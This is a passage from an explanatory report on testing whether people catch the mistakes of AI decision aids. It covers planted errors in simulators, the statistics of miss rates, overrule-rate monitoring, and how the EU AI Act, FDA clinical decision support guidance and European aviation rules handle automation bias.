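Wrong advice can't hurt anyone in a simulator, so it is a safe place to test an aid. The aid's real mistakes are better test cases than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Festor and colleagues had to invent the advice in their intensive-care simulation, so they asked specialists who were not taking part to check that the cases were credible. They also gave every doctor safe advice in the first case to establish some trust.

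A test needs separate cases for each way the aid and its user can go wrong:

- The aid misses an event.
- It raises a false alarm.
- It recognises an event but recommends the wrong action.
- It gives right advice that looks wrong at first.

The last kind shows whether people reject good advice. Testers can't skip any of these, because the Berlin students who had learned to watch for missed alarms still followed a wrong diagnosis. Some participants should also work on the same cases without the aid, so that testers can tell whether the aid misled people or the case was hard.

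People should have only as much time in the simulator as they would have on the job, unlike the intensive-care doctors, who had no time limit. Some of the aid's errors should come after a long run of good advice, when people have stopped expecting them.

### How many errors are enough?

Suppose professionals catch all 60 errors that testers plant. That sounds like proof that they can supervise the aid, but if they really missed 5% of errors, they would still have almost a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that solves

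(1 − p)^n = 0.05

where n is the number of planted errors. For large n, p is roughly 3/n.

| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After a single miss, testers would need about 475 errors instead of 300 to be equally confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

These figures assume that each error is an independent test. Sixty errors spread over six people provide less information than 60 errors spread over 60 people, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss another. If each of the six sees ten errors, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, the 60 errors provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Even if the six people caught every error, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%.

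In the intensive-care study, 38 doctors saw 76 unsafe recommendations between them and would have let 17% through (95% confidence interval 9% to 25%). At the same rate of two per doctor, a test with 300 unsafe recommendations would need 150 doctors.

Testing an aid at a realistic error rate takes far longer. If the aid is wrong once in 100 cases, participants must work through 30,000 cases to encounter 300 errors, which takes 3,500 hours at seven minutes a case. Testers therefore plant errors more often than they would occur in practice, which may make participants suspicious. The best compromise is probably to recruit many people and give each a long run of good advice with only one or two errors.

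The same arithmetic applies to the aid's own misses. If an aid had run silently throughout the Chicago police trial and flagged the danger in all 20 incidents of lethal force, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 14%. Simulated events can add to the number of test cases, but only for the kinds of event somebody thought to simulate.

An organisation can manage with fewer than 300 errors if the aid is seldom wrong in the event in question, but for a rare event there is often no trustworthy figure for its error rate.

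### The first live trial

An aid that passes in the simulator can go into limited use while someone who cannot see its advice stands by to step in. For a cardiac arrest aid, that person could be a second dispatcher listening to the call. This stage shows whether people look at the aid during real work, what they stop doing to make time for it, and how their use of it changes as they become familiar with it.

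In medicine, the DECIDE-AI guideline, published by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues in 2022, lists what researchers should report from such early trials. Its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones include how often users departed from the aid's recommendations and why, what errors occurred, how usable the aid was and how long people took to learn it. (CONSORT-AI, from 2020, is a similar guideline for randomised trials of AI.) DECIDE-AI covers only reporting, so it has no pass mark, and a trial can follow it perfectly and still be too small to find the aid's dangerous errors.

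Most early trials will be too small to show how an aid handles rare events. In a trial of 1,000 cases, an event that occurs once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of never happening. A supervised trial can reveal everyday problems, but evidence on the rare event has to come mainly from simulation.

A larger randomised trial can show whether the aid improves outcomes. Researchers could detect omission errors, which the Copenhagen trial could not detect, by switching the aid on or off for whole shifts and checking every case, flagged or not.

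### What an overrule rate hides

Once an aid is in general use, managers often watch how many of its recommendations staff overrule, because the software can count this automatically. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. In each row below, staff overrule 50 of 1,000 recommendations, the same 5% as the officers who used VioGén:

| Wrong recommendations | Which ones staff overrule | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
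|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All 50 wrong ones | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 of the wrong ones | 150 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 right ones | 10 | 50 |

The first group is perfect, the second follows most of the bad advice, and the third would do better to follow the aid every time. To tell them apart, managers need to know which recommendations were right. Experts could review a random sample of cases, including those where staff agreed with the aid, without seeing what it advised.

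For each case in the sample, the record should contain the person's own first judgement (if there was time to make one), what the screen showed, the final decision, how long it took and what eventually happened. It should also distinguish advice that staff thought dangerous from advice they merely disagreed with. Festor and colleagues did this by asking doctors separately whether they agreed and whether they would stop the treatment. Requests for help should be recorded separately. In that study, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, a difference that would not appear in a record of only acceptances and refusals.

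Even good records contain few rare events, so some organisations plant test cases in real work. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, then display a message saying the weapon was a test. This method suits work in which a false alarm causes a delay of only a few seconds. Nobody could safely send armed officers a fake report of a gun, so police would have to use drills.

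A software update can make earlier test results out of date. Kahn and colleagues report that Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added alerts to keep drivers attentive while the car steered. The update came without training, and four months later the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to systems that might be less capable. An organisation that changes its supplier could have the same problem, so it should at least repeat the simulation with planted errors.

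### Europe's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems. According to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), high-risk systems include those that classify emergency calls or set dispatch priorities. The Act also covers AI that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but it exempts military systems.

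Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text). The article mentions automation bias, but only requires suppliers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Awareness is weak protection, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

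The rule for facial recognition and other systems that identify people at a distance is more concrete. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because pairs who shared a screen in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals. However, European or national law can waive the rule for police on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate, so it may not apply to arrests like those in Detroit and Reno.

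Organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That is short for a rare event, because an organisation that meets the event once a year and deletes its logs after six months will usually have no logs of the last one to compare with the next.

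According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, suppliers must test a system before selling it, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. The tests must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and suppliers must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. The article does not mention testing whether people catch wrong advice. One could argue that suppliers can't meet these obligations without such a test, but a supplier might instead point to a stop button and a warning in the manual. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight.

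None of these duties applies yet. The first were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law, with these dates:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
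|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as emergency dispatch and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems already in service when the duties begin | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in service are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

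A technical standard could still add a test of the people who use an aid. The draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, was open for comment until 7 October 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as requirements and guidance, mainly for suppliers, that apply to every sector. A standard that broad may leave each industry to decide how many errors to plant in such a test, and of what kinds.

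### When the FDA thinks a doctor has no time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software that advises clinicians and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where it draws the line. The agency issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January, replacing a version only three weeks old. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

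1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis of each recommendation independently.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from routine data can avoid active regulation, but one that predicts trouble within 24 hours cannot. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance had addressed urgency mainly under the third condition.

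The FDA justifies this by saying that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing a 2004 conference paper. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, but the rule is sensible because someone with no time to check can't catch an error, whether or not they trust the machine.

The third condition fits the evidence less well. The FDA counts a ranked list of options as support for the clinician's judgement. It is stricter about software that gives a single answer, though it tolerates such software if only one option is clinically appropriate. But in the simulated battle experiment, wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy whether the aid ranked several options or showed just one.

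Urgent aids therefore remain medical devices under FDA oversight, but the guidance does not specify what their makers must prove. It says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. For devices that could cause serious harm if used incorrectly, separate FDA guidance from 2016 recommends testing with at least 15 people from each user group. A test with 15 people can reveal a confusing screen, but even if each of them caught one planted error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%.

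### Aviation and human-AI teaming

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that sorts systems by how much they do. A Level 1 system assists a person. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", in which the system either carries out tasks to help the person reach their goal or works with the person towards a shared goal. The agency wants developers to provide explanations that suit the situation and the time available. It also wants them to assess whether users could lose skills and to plan training to counter this, which neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires. In November 2025 it published a first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

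Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI in aircraft. Since 27 July 2026, however, the Omnibus has required new European aviation rules on safety-related AI to take into account the Act's design and testing requirements, which include Articles 9 and 14 but not users' duties under Article 26.

Aviation also has older rules that come closer to testing people. To certify a large airliner, a manufacturer must show that trained crews can use the cockpit equipment safely and manage their own errors. It often does this by watching pilots in a simulator. The design must also limit the effects of false alerts. These rules would give a regulator good grounds to ask how pilots respond to wrong advice, but they don't set a minimum share of wrong advice that pilots must catch.

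| | Design | Training | Proof | Explicit test against wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People can understand, override and stop the system | Overseers need the necessary training | Tests against thresholds set beforehand | No |
| FDA guidance on exempt software | Clinicians can review the reasons | Users need enough training to understand them | Usability tests in some cases | No |
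| European aviation guidance on AI | Explanations suit the situation and the time | Training covers new skills and loss of old ones | Evidence that people and system work together safely | No |

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, which would check that people understand a system before they rely on it. Pilots already have to qualify on each type of airliner. But someone can pass an examination and still follow a false alert, as Mosier's pilots did after years of such training. To learn how people behave, a regulator could require suppliers to report, from realistic simulations, how many errors of each kind they planted, how many the users caught, and how much right advice the users rejected.
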